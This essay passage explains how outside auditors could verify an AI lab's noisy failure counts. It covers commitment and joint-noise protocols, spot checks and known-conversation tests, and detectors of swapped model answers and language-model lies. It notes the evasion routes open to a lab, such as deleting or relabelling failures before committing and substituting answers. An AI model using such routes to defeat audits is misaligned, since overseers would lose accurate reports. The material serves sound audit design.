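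On 10 September 2021, Facebook announced that the data it had given misinformation researchers mistakenly left out every US user with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. Alba (2021), in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, reported that researchers had used the data for two years, and that Facebook believed the figures for other countries were accurate.

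Smith (2021), in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*, reports that Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error by comparing the dataset with figures that Facebook had published separately about its most popular posts. Meta's FAQ reasonably discourages researchers from using other datasets to estimate true counts, because those datasets cover different accounts, but a comparison with outside figures can still expose an omission, as it did here.

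The missing half of US users was far larger than the noise in any national total, yet the error lasted more than a year and a half after the launch. Differential privacy couldn't have prevented it, because leaving people out doesn't breach its privacy guarantee.

Facebook blamed a technical issue, as Towey reported in *Facebook admits it messed up again*. It seems to have been an honest mistake, because it made Facebook look worse. When Allen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the corrected data, the share of clicks on fake news fell from 10% to 7%. A lab could make the same kind of mistake in an audit, and a lab that wanted to hide failures would probably choose an omission that was harder to find.

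### How to check the noise

Biswas and Cormode designed a protocol that proves a publisher added the right noise without revealing it. Adapted to an audit, it works as follows:

1. **The lab commits to its records.** Before the audit, it gives the auditor a commitment to each label, which is a number that hides the label but prevents the lab from changing it. The formula is Com(x, r) = g^x · h^r, where x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, r is a secret random number, and g and h are public. Multiplying commitments together gives a commitment to the sum of their labels.
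2. **The lab and the auditor generate the noise together.** The noise is the number of heads in a long series of coin flips. For each flip, the lab commits to a secret bit and proves that it is 0 or 1. The two sides then create a public random bit by each committing to a random number before either reveals theirs. If the public bit is 1, the lab reverses its secret bit. The lab can't steer the outcome because it chose its bit first, and the auditor can't learn the outcome because the lab's bit stays secret.
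3. **The lab proves that it added this noise.** It publishes the number of failures plus the number of heads, along with a matching combination of its secret random numbers. The auditor multiplies all the commitments together and checks that the result agrees. The auditor then subtracts half the number of flips, which is the average number of heads.

Biswas and Cormode timed this for one count over a million records, with 262,144 coin flips, on an eight-core Apple M1 computer. Proving that the secret bits were valid took 6.6 seconds, checking the proofs took 6.7 seconds, and generating the public bits took 5.0 seconds. The other steps took less than half a second. These times exclude network communication.

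Most audits would need far fewer flips. The paper gives ε = 0.88 for this experiment, but its own formula gives about 0.05. By that formula, a count at ε = 1 and δ = one in a million needs about 1,450 flips, which would take about a tenth of a second at the measured speed.

The loss of accuracy is more serious. With 1,450 flips, the noise has a standard deviation of about 19 failures, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise at ε = 1. The formula seems conservative, since Gaussian noise gives the same guarantee with a standard deviation of about 4 or 5. But an auditor who used the protocol as published would be unlikely to notice a category with 12 failures.

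The proof also assumes that some calculations are too hard for any real computer. Biswas and Cormode show that this kind of assumption is unavoidable, because no such protocol can withstand both a lab and an auditor with unlimited computing power.

### How to check the data

In the original protocol, the people who supply the data publish commitments to their own answers, so the publisher can't drop or change an answer without detection. A lab that runs its own tests makes all the commitments itself, so it could delete failures before committing and still pass every check on the noise.

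One solution is for a third party to vouch for the data. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (Munilla Garrido, Babel and Sedlmeir, 2022) discusses proving that a noisy answer about someone's age came from a digitally signed ID card. In an audit, secure hardware could similarly sign each output as the model produces it.

Without such signatures, the auditor can pick committed records at random and ask the lab to open them. These are real conversations, so the auditor would need to read them under confidentiality terms. Finding a few false labels also takes a lot of reading. If the lab relabelled 12 failures among 10,000 conversations, an auditor who read 200 would have a 22% chance of finding at least one, and would need to read about 2,200 for a 95% chance. If the auditor already suspected the right category, reading the 40 conversations in it would be enough.

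Spot checks can't reveal a record that the lab never committed to. To detect missing records, the auditor needs to know about some records independently, for example by holding conversations with the model through ordinary accounts and later asking the lab to show that they are in the file. A similar check could have caught Facebook's error quickly. If ten randomly chosen US users had let an auditor look for their records, the chance that all ten were present would have been about 0.1%. A lab that deletes only failures is harder to catch, because the auditor's own conversations have to include some failures.

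| Check | What it shows about the noise | What it shows about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments before the audit | Nothing | The lab hasn't changed the records since |
| Jointly generated randomness | The lab didn't choose the noise | Nothing |
| Proof of the noisy count | The lab added the agreed noise | The count matches the committed records |
| Spot checks of raw records | Nothing | Whether the sampled labels are right |
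| Looking for known conversations | Nothing | Whether those conversations are in the file |

### What access to the model adds

A lab could also falsify its answers during an audit by swapping in the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues tested how well an auditor could detect such swaps in 1,500 small models that sort inputs into two classes. To make each swap hard to spot, they chose a similar input that the model had put in the opposite class with similar confidence.

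They then trained a detector and tested it on classifiers it had not seen. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

When the detector had only the model's predictions, it scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score for each answer raised this by 0.08 on average. Of the model's three internal layers, the one nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05. With all of this information, the detector averaged about 0.69, which might justify a closer look but is far from proof of manipulation. More queries improved the score up to about 100 per model.

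A file of pass and fail labels resembles the predictions-only case, so better analysis of the labels probably won't help an auditor detect swapped answers. A lab could also try to falsify the internal data, but Goyal and colleagues argue that faking data from many layers is harder than changing an answer.

These classifiers had only five input features, and the result may not carry over to large language models. The same study also tested detectors on four language models, but they were detecting the model's lies rather than falsified audit answers. With the most data and full access, these detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. A detector for falsified audit answers might do similarly badly on a method of falsification it had not been trained on.
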